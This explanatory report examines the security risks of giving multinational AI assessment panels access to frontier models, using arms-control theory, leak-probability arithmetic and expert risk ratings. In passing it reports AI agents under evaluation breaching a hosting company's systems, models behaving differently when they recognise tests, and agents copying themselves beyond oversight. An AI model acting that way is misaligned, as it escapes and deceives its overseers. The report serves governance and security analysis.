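# Espionage and leakage risks of giving multinational panels access to frontier AI systems

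## What the panels are, what access would mean and what could leak

Two international panels of experts assess artificial intelligence (AI) for governments. One produces the International AI Safety Report, and the other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both include experts from countries that compete with each other in AI, and both work from existing research. Some people want the panels to see more than that. Critics fear that whatever a panel saw could reach a rival government, a rival company or a criminal group.

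Suppose a company in the United States (US) has trained a new model, has not released it, and has tested in-house whether it can break into computer networks. Should the company let a panel with American, Chinese and Russian members try the model? Should it show them the test results? A Chinese developer would face the same choice. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes in its preliminary July report that companies in those two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. The dispute is about frontier AI systems, the most capable of these models at any given time.

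### The two panels

The International AI Safety Report originated at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom (UK) held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A writing team drafts the text, an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations comments on it, and the chair has the final say.

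In July 2025 the UK government's membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* showed Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as China's nominee and Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, as the US nominee. Russia had no nominee. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed China as a nominating country, but no longer listed the US.

The UN panel is younger. The UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution A/RES/79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They are to issue assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, in one annual report and in shorter thematic briefs. The mandate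 excludes military uses of AI.

The Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, although Ukraine saw a possible conflict of interest in Russia's nominee, as Digital Watch reported in *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members come from 37 countries. Two are American, two are Chinese and one is Russian.

The members' employers matter as much as their nationalities. According to the panel's *Panel Members* page, the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, a bank that also builds AI models. Jian Wang, one of the two Chinese members, founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institute. Other members work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. The Iranian member teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pennsylvania. If a US developer opened its files to this group,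 staff of its direct domestic competitors would have access to them, as would nationals of rival states.

Neither panel has any right of access to models. Resolution 79/325 contains no clause on access to AI systems, company data or company premises. In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that it met once in person for three days, held more than 60 online meetings and analysed existing research. It does not mention inspecting a model. The Safety Report's ground rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), define the reports as syntheses of scientific literature and give nobody a right to examine a system.

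Access would therefore require developers' consent. The resolution leaves some room for this. The UN panel may form working groups and consult outside experts informally, and the Assembly encouraged private companies to support its work, so a developer could already invite members in. But the resolution sets out no procedure for handling confidential material, and it is unclear who would write one. Governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and adopted a vague text instead, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a June 2026 analysis by a former negotiator for the developing countries. The text does not specify how the panel's rules of procedure will be set.

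### Three levels of access

Shallow access, also called black-box access, means sending prompts to a model and reading its answers. A panel member might receive an account for the unreleased model in the example above and ask it to find the flaws in a practice network.

Partial access, or grey-box access, also lets an assessor see some of the model's internals or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples the assessor chooses. The model stays on the developer's machines. An assessor could use fine-tuning to measure how much extra training it takes before the model stops refusing dangerous requests.

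Deep access, or white-box access, extends to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its internal states while it computes, its training data, or the developer's internal documents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the example of a classifier, a small trained program that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. Nobody can build such a classifier from the model's answers alone.

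Most forms of deep access do not involve giving anyone a copy of the model. A panel member who reads an internal test report does not see the weights. A researcher who runs a measurement on the developer's own machines may record the model's internal states without having any way to take the weights. In the example of the US company, trying out the model would count as shallow access and reading the test results as deep access, even though reading them requires no technical connection to the model.

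### Why published research is not enough

The basic difficulty is that developers know far more about their systems than anyone else and largely choose what to reveal. Even government experts mainly receive the test data that companies decide to share, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found, and the companies under evaluation have designed most of the evaluation methods. The panel's own work suffers from this. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that it criticises developers for assessing themselves and then rests its claims about AI capabilities heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. (Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.)

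Published results also arrive late, and test scores have become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and that testing teams with limited access or resources frequently miss flaws. An assessor who suspects a model is hiding an ability has a reason to look inside it, and published papers cannot substitute for that when the model is closed.

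In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel's first thematic brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is about the breach. The brief's conclusions concern how developers train agents and whether agents conceal what they do. The best evidence on both points would be in a developer's training records and logs, which the panel has no power to ask for.

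This is a good argument for giving somebody independent deep access, but a weaker one for giving it to a panel of 40 people from 37 countries. In discussing the honesty classifier, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that outsiders can check closed models this way only if "trusted evaluation organizations" get deeper access, and it does not name itself as one of them. It also expects national security concerns to restrict who can use the most powerful models.

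### What could leak, and who would gain

The first kind of secret is the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without paying to train it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that when a developer publishes weights, users can fine-tune the safeguards away, and the developer can neither watch what they do nor take the model back. A theft would have the same effects. A rival state or company with its own data centres would gain the most. By the panel's figures, the US had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. If the thief posted the weights online, smaller groups would gain too.

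Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to build and train a model, such as which data to use, in what order, and with which methods. They would mostly benefit other developers, because only an organisation that can afford to train a frontier model can use them. To such a developer, they might be worth more than the weights, since they help with the next model as well as the present one. A criminal group would have almost no use for them, but Alibaba, Google DeepMind and Meta all would.

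Hazardous capability findings are test results that show what dangerous tasks a model can perform and how the testers got it to perform them. The testers' methods are the more sensitive part. A rival government could learn something about the other side's abilities from a statement that a model broke into a practice network. A record of the prompts, the software tools and the number of attempts amounts to a set of instructions that a hostile intelligence service or a criminal group could try on whatever model it already has, without needing a data centre or research staff.

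These findings are also the secret most relevant to a panel's work. A panel can assess risk without holding weights and has little need to know how a company mixes its training data, but it can hardly write about dangerous capabilities without evidence of them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the misuse of chemistry and biology by non-state groups among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Developers have the most reason to keep secret the kind of evidence that would fill that gap. The ban on military topics removes some of the problem, because the panel treats chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate wherever it touches the military domain, but criminal and terrorist misuse remains within the mandate.

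### How it could leak

People tend to think first of deliberate espionage, in which a panel member or staffer joins or stays to collect secrets for a government or company. The rules against it are strict on paper. Members of the UN panel count as "experts on mission", and the UN's *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002) forbid such experts to take instructions from any government. The regulations also forbid them to pass non-public information to any government, person or other entity without authorisation, and this still applies after they leave.

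A spy would sign that declaration too, and the selection criteria listed in the panel's *FAQ* do not include security vetting. The criteria are expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective and a balance of regions and genders, along with disclosure of conflicts of interest. A member who broke the rules would answer to the UN, and only the Secretary-General could decide whether legal immunity applied and whether to waive it. A company that had lost its secrets would have to wait for that decision.

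Even a member who joined in good faith may come under pressure from their home state. Officials might ask a scientist for a private briefing after a laboratory visit, and the scientist might find it hard to refuse. Membership is unpaid, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*, so members rely on other employers, some of which depend on governments. Vetting at appointment would not catch this, since the pressure may come years later.

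The separation between experts and governments is even weaker on the Safety Report. Several nominees on the 2025 list, including the American, were serving officials, and part of the nominees' role is to share and promote the findings in their own countries. The 2024 ground rules have no equivalent to the UN's ban on passing non-public information to governments. If a civil servant told a minister what a developer had shown the panel, both might see that as part of the civil servant's job.

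Hackers could also break into a member's or the secretariat's computers. The UN panel did most of its early work online, with members spread across the world and support staff from the UN's digital technology office, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and other bodies. Each laptop and shared folder would be a possible target while it held sensitive material. An intelligence service could attack them without having a compatriot on the panel, so China and Russia could still do so if the Chinese and Russian members were removed. The easiest target might be a member from a friendly country who has a poorly protected university account.

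Panel members could also disclose information by accident. A member might mention a striking result at a conference, or a drafter might include too much detail. Both panels write for publication and circulate their drafts widely beforehand. Reviewers of the 2026 Safety Report included the government nominees, civil society groups and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, so a careless sentence about one developer's model could reach its competitors before any editor noticed. Working quickly adds to the risk. The UN panel finished its first report within about three months of its first meeting, and it released its brief on the OpenAI incident as an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders would have it at the General Assembly in September.

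## Theory: why access that reassures a rival can also endanger the host

Governments have faced a version of this problem in arms control. A state that wants to prove it is keeping an agreement has to let its rival inspect, and the rival may see things that would help it in a war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the transparency-security trade-off and builds a formal model of it. The paper is about weapons treaties, but later writers have applied its argument to AI.

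### The model

Two states, A and B, are in dispute over something both value, such as territory. In each period A either offers B a share or starts a conflict, which can mean a war or an arms race. If B accepts the offer, it then decides whether to work secretly on new weapons. The work costs k per period and succeeds with probability λ. Once B has the weapons, A finds out and has to offer B a larger share from then on, so A wants to catch the attempt early.

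A's chance of catching an attempt that has not yet succeeded, τ, depends on how open B is. If B stays closed, A can rely only on its spies and satellites. Admitting inspectors raises τ, but the inspectors may also learn where B's bases are and how well B defends them, which would help A and hurt B in a conflict.

Suppose B promises not to arm and A promises better offers in return. The deal has to meet two conditions. Under the transparency requirement, B must expect to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain:

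δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ, a number below 1, is the weight the states give to the next period relative to the present one. S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming and conflict. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. The left side is the most that B can lose, weighted by the chance that A finds out. The right side is the expected gain from arming, minus its cost.

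Under the security requirement, A must not learn so much that it would rather use the knowledge than keep the deal:

1 + δW + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W is what a conflict with an open B is worth to A. N is B's value once it has the new weapons, and V is B's value if the deal has collapsed and the weapons are not ready. The 1 represents the current period, which A and B have already divided. The right side is the total available to share. If the left side is larger, no division can satisfy both A, which could attack, and B, which could expel the inspectors and arm.

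An example with invented numbers shows how the two conditions interact. Let δ be 0.9, so the total value is 10. A conflict with a closed B is worth 6.5 to A and 3 to B, and destroys the remaining 0.5. New weapons would raise B's value to 7. Work on them costs 0.1 per period and succeeds one time in ten. A then needs to detect at least 53% of attempts. If satellites can do that, the states need no inspectors. If satellites detect only 30%, the states need inspectors, who raise the figure to 60% but also learn things that shift value from B to A in a conflict. With a shift of 0.2, the left side of the second condition is 9.99, and the deal meets both conditions. With a shift of 0.3, it is 10.08, and the deal fails. The states could reduce the shift by cutting back inspections, but if detection then fell below the minimum, no level of openness would meet both conditions.

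If inspectors learned only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible in this model, however strong B's temptation to cheat, because B could open up until A was almost certain to catch any cheating. Agreements fail because inspectors also see other things. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and inspect each other, which is closer to the position of the US and China. They find that a severe trade-off on either side is enough to block a deal.

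### Three historical tests

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US could not tell from its own intelligence whether Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. To find out, inspectors would have had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded his life, while the US was helping his opponents to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the inspections, which senior officials in Washington took as a sign of guilt.

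Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so spies could check compliance. Limits on aircraft and soldiers would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them because they would have seen that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Britain was particularly worried that France, a friendly country, might learn of the shortages and stop trusting the British guarantee against a German attack.

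The US and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but later limited missiles in SALT I. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, which had made inspections unnecessary. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, however, did need inspectors. The US first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them itself. It later asked for access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

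The model fits all three periods, although Coe and Vaynman chose them and other explanations remain possible. The 1987 treaty is the most useful case for anyone designing access to AI, because the missiles were the same in both rounds and better procedures helped make a dangerous inspection tolerable. Another cause was that Soviet leaders had come to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide incompetence.

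### What makes the trade-off severe

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two properties of a technology matter most. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks like one that enriches it for bombs. The harder the uses are to tell apart, the more an inspector has to see. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more an inspector learns about matters outside the agreement.

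Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies in this way and compared the results with the record of negotiations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects (long-range missiles after 1970) | Agreements with restricted inspections or none (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" with almost no agreements (cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970) |

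Their explanation of the missile talks differs from the one Vaynman had given earlier with Coe. By the 1970s the superpowers kept military missiles in silos and launched space rockets from well-known sites, which made the two easier to tell apart regardless of how good the satellites were. Better satellites and this separation probably both helped, but it is impossible to tell from the history how much each contributed.

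Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They argue that only the code would show whether a system was military or civilian, and that states would use similar algorithms in so many places that revealing one could expose others. They suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead, because others can observe its effects, although any response would then come only after the damage. Their forecast is based on analogy, because AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied.

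Katzke and Futerman (2024), however, argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a project to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, would need the very largest data centres, so others could recognise it, and that the economy would not yet depend on its product. That may be true of a secret state programme, but it is less convincing for the companies a panel would want to visit, because they sell their models. Katzke and Futerman's other argument, that states should accept that some secrets will leak if an agreement prevents a large enough disaster, applies more widely.

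The risk to the host also depends on the method of inspection. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, uses the term "demonstrable control" for a host's ability to limit what a monitor collects and to check afterwards what it did collect. A host has little demonstrable control over human inspectors. It can choose their route and confiscate their notes, but it cannot stop them looking around or find out what they remember. A fixed camera is easier to limit. Panel members are human inspectors in this sense, and many would understand what they saw better than an ordinary inspector would.

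Vaynman judges that using AI for monitoring makes agreements less likely on balance. Hosts used to have a fair idea of which details to hide. If a rival can use AI to combine small pieces of information from many sources, a host can no longer be sure that any detail is harmless. She also points out that an inspection adds no risk if it shows a rival only what the rival can already see. A developer therefore loses little by showing a panel what any paying customer could find out.

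### Who decides how much checking is enough

In early 1963 the US wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, nor could they show how many inspections would be enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) uses this dispute to introduce an argument by Nancy Gallagher, who has written a history of the politics of nuclear verification. She argues that measurements narrow the range of reasonable answers, but governments decide how much doubt can remain for verification to count as "adequate". Opponents of a test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion in a large cavern, and they assumed the conditions in which this would be easiest. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be. Both sides had real evidence, but it did not settle the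 disagreement.

Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, argues that in AI these problems reinforce one another. He imagines an agreement between the US and China to declare every training run above a certain size. Each side fears spying, so it restricts what the monitors see. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents use to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which revives the fear of spying. Better AI makes this worse, because the software that detects a forbidden training run can also infer a laboratory's schedule from the same records. Hosts then judge each disclosure by the most a rival might ever learn from it, including with future systems.

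Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is that the monitoring system should deliver the answer to the agreed question and as little else as possible. The host should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley admits that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile state, though researchers have measured and reduced leakage in a few narrow tasks. He also proposes that a cleared or jointly trusted panel test disputed claims about evasion, keep its methods secret and publish its conclusions with their margins of error.

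The feedback loop is plausible, but Daley argues for it from precedent, and there is no AI treaty to test it against. The 1987 missile treaty suggests that negotiators can sometimes escape such a loop. Filterability is the more useful idea for a panel, because a developer can apply it without a treaty. The developer could run the panel's test itself and hand over the result without the prompts or logs.

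### From treaties to panels

A panel differs from a treaty inspectorate in ways that both help and hurt the case for access. It has no agreement to enforce, so it does not need to detect cheating, and no minimum level of transparency is required. In the invented example, inspectors who detected 40% of attempts were useless because the deal needed 53%, but a panel that removes 40% of the doubt about a model's abilities is still useful. The finding that sometimes no level of openness will work therefore does not apply to panels, which can stop at whatever level the host finds safe.

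Distinguishability also matters less, because a panel checking whether a model can break into computer networks does not have to find out whether its owner intends to use it for war. Integration still matters, because a general-purpose model has many abilities and a close look at one may reveal others. In Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, AI would then move from the dead zone to the group with warships and aircraft, for which states either limited what inspectors could see or did without inspectors.

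Panels need some assurance that what they see is genuine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors watch a developer's own tests, but warns that it may be hard to give them enough access to be sure the right model is being tested without creating security risks. A panel faces the same difficulty, but a mistake would matter less because no sanctions depend on its findings.

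The security requirement still applies, and in some respects it becomes harder to meet. In the model, B has one rival to fear, but a developer that admitted the UN panel would have to consider many governments as well as its own competitors. A state that exploited what it learned under a treaty would lose the treaty's benefits, whereas a government that received secrets from a panel member would have much less to lose.

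The host also gets less in return than in the model, where A rewards B for opening up. A company that admits a panel bears the whole risk of a leak, while every government shares the benefit of a better report. It might therefore refuse access that would be good for the world, unless its own government paid or pressured it. The Iraqi case suggests that refusing is also risky, because rivals may assume that a developer that denies access is hiding something dangerous.

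Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could ease the trade-off by inspecting a state and reporting only whether it complies. They warn that this works only if both sides trust the third party and neither can infiltrate it. A panel is also poorly suited to this role because it has to explain its conclusions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines a leak as any unauthorised access and assumes that access solely for checking agreed rules is authorised. A panel has no such rules to check, so authorised access would have to be defined in a confidentiality procedure, which the UN resolution leaves out.

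Overall, the theory supports some access for panels more strongly than it supports inspections under an AI treaty, because a panel can learn something useful from a narrow view. It supports deep access less strongly for panels than for treaty inspections. A treaty might be worthless without deep access, which would be a reason to accept the danger, but that reason rarely applies to a panel.

### Putting numbers on the added risk

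Secrets can leak without a panel, so the relevant risk is how much the panel increases the chance of a leak or the damage from one. Let q be the probability that a rival obtains a particular secret without the panel over some period, and r the probability that it leaks through the panel. If the two events are independent, the probability of at least one leak is q + r − qr, so the panel adds r(1 − q) to the probability of a leak.

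The numbers in this example are invented. With q = 0.30 and r = 0.02, the added risk is 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014, and the total rises from 30% to 31.4%. If a leak would cost $10 billion, the panel's access has an expected cost of $140 million. Suppose the assessment is worth $100 million to the world, perhaps because governments prepare earlier for a dangerous ability. Access then costs more than it is worth unless safeguards cut r below about 1.4%.

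| Case | q | r | Loss | Added risk | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.02 | $10 billion | 0.014 | $140 million |
| Well-guarded developer | 0.05 | 0.02 | $10 billion | 0.019 | $190 million |
| Poorly guarded developer | 0.60 | 0.02 | $10 billion | 0.008 | $80 million |
| Careful panel | 0.30 | 0.002 | $10 billion | 0.0014 | $14 million |
| Careless panel | 0.30 | 0.10 | $10 billion | 0.07 | $700 million |
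| Less valuable secret | 0.30 | 0.02 | $1 billion | 0.014 | $14 million |
| More valuable secret | 0.30 | 0.02 | $100 billion | 0.014 | $1.4 billion |

The result depends much more on the panel's own security and the value of the secret than on the developer's existing exposure. Raising q from 5% to 60% cuts the expected cost by only a little more than half, so "the Chinese will steal it anyway" is a weaker argument for access than it sounds. The argument also assumes that a second leak does no harm. Even if one government has already stolen the secret, a leak from the panel to another government or a criminal group adds damage. If the second leak did as much damage as the first, the expected cost at the starting point would be r times the loss, or $200 million.

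The assumption of independence is doubtful as well. The same hackers may attack both a developer and a panel member's laptop, and they may succeed at both or at neither. If three quarters of the panel's leaks happened in cases where the secret was lost anyway, the added risk would fall from 0.014 to 0.005. But a visit could also make other thefts easier, for instance if a member's account gave hackers a way into the company's network. If this raised q from 0.30 to 0.33, the total risk would reach 34.3%, and the added risk would be about three times what the simple formula gives. A company might also tighten its security before admitting a panel and end up safer than before. In general, the added risk is the probability of a leak with the panel minus the probability without it, and r(1 − q) is the simplest case.

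A more serious objection is that some losses can't be estimated. A company might roughly estimate what a competitor would gain from its training methods, but nobody can estimate the harm from a recipe that helps a terrorist group make a pathogen. If there is a 1% chance that a leak would cost $1 trillion and a 99% chance that it would cost $10 billion, the average loss is about $20 billion, and half of it depends on the 1% figure, which is a guess. A cautious developer will plan for the worst case, as Daley predicts, and in the worst case almost any r looks too high. The same uncertainty affects the benefit, though, since an assessment that helped to prevent a catastrophe could be worth just as much. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable, as in 1963, because it can't be calculated.

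The calculation can show which estimates matter. The value of r depends on the secret and the kind of access. When a panel member only reads a test report, r is zero for the weights but might be high for hazardous capability findings. A developer would therefore have to repeat the calculation for each combination, with estimates from people who know how attackers work.

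## What security experts think each kind of access exposes

Security researchers have ranked the dangers of access in several studies of outside testers, joint work between rival states, and theft from AI companies. None estimates the probability of a leak or examines access for a multinational panel, so a developer trying to estimate r would have to adapt their findings.

### Outside testers

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the most detailed ranking by type of access. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, published it in May. The study draws on 39 experts from AI companies, testing organisations, government and civil society, mostly through three online workshops held between October and December 2025. Google, which would have to open its own models to outside testers, supported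 the project. The study covers only access to closed models by testing companies and independent researchers. It leaves out government regulators and does not consider multinational panels.

Hurel and colleagues distinguish seven risks:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training another model on the first one's outputs.
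- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a hidden backdoor.
- **Safety bypass:** someone gets around the safeguards without changing the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive information escapes by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker steals a tester's login.
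- **Access persistence:** a tester's access stays open after the work has ended, and somebody exploits it.

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model's abilities to cause harm, as a possible outcome of the others. They then rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means that the access is a main means of attack, and that the attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that it helps substantially, and "low" that it contributes little or indirectly. These are the ratings most relevant to a panel, with a dash where they gave none:

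| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Writing to internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Settings and system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
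| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Security experts rate the risk of theft as high when someone can read a model's internals, because a person who can read the weights may be able to copy them. They also rate the risk of reconstruction as high for access to training data, because the data comes with the methods and the data pipeline, which together amount to a blueprint for rebuilding the model. They rate the risk of theft through queries as medium because of distillation, in which someone trains another model to imitate the original's outputs.

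Hurel and colleagues judge that writing to internals carries the most risk. They rate it high for weaponisation and access persistence, in addition to the two high ratings in the table. Fine-tuning, which a panel might well request, counts as writing to internals, so this risk begins at partial access. The danger is smaller if the developer sets up a separate copy for the panel in an isolated environment and deletes it afterwards, because no customer then uses the altered model.

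The experts rank queries and evaluation results as the lowest risk overall. This ranking is loose, since settings and system prompts have no high ratings at all, while evaluation results are rated high for accidental exposure. It is also not very reassuring for a panel, because evaluation results include the hazardous capability findings that a panel most needs. A panel has many more chances to disclose these findings by mistake than a testing company does, because it writes for publication, while a testing company usually reports to the developer that hired it.

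The ratings also cover only how much a type of access helps an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. A developer therefore can't put them into the formula for added risk, and access rated "medium" for one secret may lead to more damage than access rated "high" for another. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and open to revision, and note that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their real cases are mostly ordinary thefts, misuse and security lapses, not testers betraying a developer.

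The experts did not conclude that developers should keep testers out. Participants at a May 2026 event on the study said that access through the ordinary customer interface is no longer enough for testing advanced models, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*. Because models can recognise tests, testers may also need to see raw reasoning and internal states. Participants also wanted more involvement from outside Western institutions. These wishes are reasonable, but together they would let more people see more sensitive material.

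### Which safeguards would work for a panel

Hurel and colleagues list controls for most of the risks:

| Risk | Main controls |
|---|---|
| Theft | Secure enclaves that allow no export, session logs, screening of personnel, a duty to destroy data |
| Reconstruction | Need-to-know access, review of query patterns, a ban on logging outputs for distillation |
| Safety bypass | Fine-tuning in isolation, time limits on attempts to break the safeguards |
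| Weaponisation | Access by level of clearance, vetting, a duty to tell the developer of dangerous abilities within a set number of hours |
| Accidental exposure | Software that detects sensitive data leaving, security training, notification of incidents |
| Stolen credentials | Multifactor authentication, hardware keys, a check of the tester's own security before access begins |
| Lingering access | Logins that expire automatically, a checklist for ending access |

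The list has no row for manipulation, even though writing to internals has the worst ratings. Isolated fine-tuning would cover part of that gap.

The developer is responsible for the technical controls, most of which would work equally well whoever the visitor was. For example, an expired login would keep out a UN panel member as well as a contractor. A secure enclave's performance has to be tested, but it does not depend on the visitor's good faith.

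The procedural and contractual controls are much harder to apply to a panel. Hurel and colleagues assume that the tester has signed a contract or a memorandum with the developer. A testing company that broke its contract could be sued and lose its clients, but immunity might protect a UN panel member from a lawsuit. Checking the panel's security would also mean checking the secretariat and the members' many employers. And no rule can make members forget what they saw, even if they delete their files at the end of a visit.

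### What rivals can safely work on together

Hurel and colleagues do not ask what changes when the visitor comes from a rival state. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues take up that question for safety research. (Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, is one of them.) They identify four risks. Joint work might advance the abilities of AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give somebody an opportunity to do harm, such as planting a backdoor. They then rate four areas of work:

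| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

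Protocols, such as a common format for reporting accidents, are the easiest to share because they mostly contain what everybody already knows. There is a precedent from the early 1960s, when the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised firing of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough that American officials could explain them without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

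Verification means checking a claim that both sides have agreed on in advance, such as how much computing power a training run used, so the verifier does not need to learn anything else. Inspectors in a data centre could still learn about its hardware and security, and a state that helped design the checking system could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

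Infrastructure is harder to share safely because it has many uses. A shared computing cluster for safety research could also train a harmful model, and connecting it to national systems might reveal how those systems work. Evaluations also carry more risk, since they are designed to reveal what a model can do. In chemistry, biology or hacking, a good test also contains specialist knowledge that a government may want to keep from its rivals.

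Elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out a model's best performance, is often the most sensitive part of an evaluation. Because an attacker would keep trying after one poor answer, testers vary the prompts, give the model software tools or fine-tune it until its score stops rising. The methods that raise the score may also make other models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", an instruction that greatly improved results on many tasks and that some developers later built into their products. Anyone trying to build a model with a dangerous capability can also use a test for that capability to check whether each change has helped.

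No rating is above moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues say that governments need not avoid the harder areas. They did not try to weigh the benefits. Many tests, such as those for bias or for performance in different languages, also involve little that is secret, and an international group has an advantage in the language tests.

Bucknall and colleagues class literature reviews such as the International AI Safety Report as protocols, the category in which rivals can cooperate most easily. The panels' present work is therefore about as safe as such cooperation can be. If a panel started to test unreleased models, its work would fall into one of the two hardest categories.

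### What a conversation can give away

A panel member can reveal a secret without handing over a file. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, examined this problem for unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, known as track II dialogues. They distinguish two dangers. Proliferation means spreading knowledge of how to build AI systems with more offensive or dual-use abilities. Unintended capabilities disclosure means revealing, against a government's wishes, how advanced a country's or a company's systems are. A rival could exploit such a disclosure without learning how to build the systems. It might invest in the weapons the other side cannot defend against, or act more boldly because it no longer fears an unknown capability.

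Guest and Williams find that many topics carry little of either danger if participants use only public information. Experts can compare national regulations, discuss which risks need international rules, agree on "red lines", review published research on accidents, and share their experience of running audits. Some technical work, such as methods for detecting abnormal model behavior, is also fairly safe to share because it does little to make models more useful.

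Guest and Williams distinguish between two kinds of ability that evaluations test. Offensive abilities, such as knowledge of how to make biological weapons, are dangerous to discuss in detail because the test methods show how to bring them out. Evasive abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself to a server outside the developer's control, would help it escape human oversight. Guest and Williams consider these safer to discuss, since a rival could hardly use another country's runaway model as a weapon against that country. They concede that the methods for testing evasive abilities might help somebody build better AI agents.

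Loss of control has become harder to separate from security-sensitive subjects since 2024. When AI agents breached Hugging Face, the incident was both an apparent failure of control and a successful cyberattack. A full account of how they did it would interest both safety researchers and military hackers. A panel that studies loss of control therefore can't assume that its subject poses no security risk.

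Guest and Williams also show that the choice of topic can give information away. If American participants keep returning to AI-designed biological weapons, their Chinese counterparts may infer, rightly or wrongly, that an unreleased American model has become good at biology. News that a developer has suddenly tightened its precautions could have the same effect. Some advice on testing makes sense only for models above a certain level of capability, so a person who offers it implies that they have such a model.

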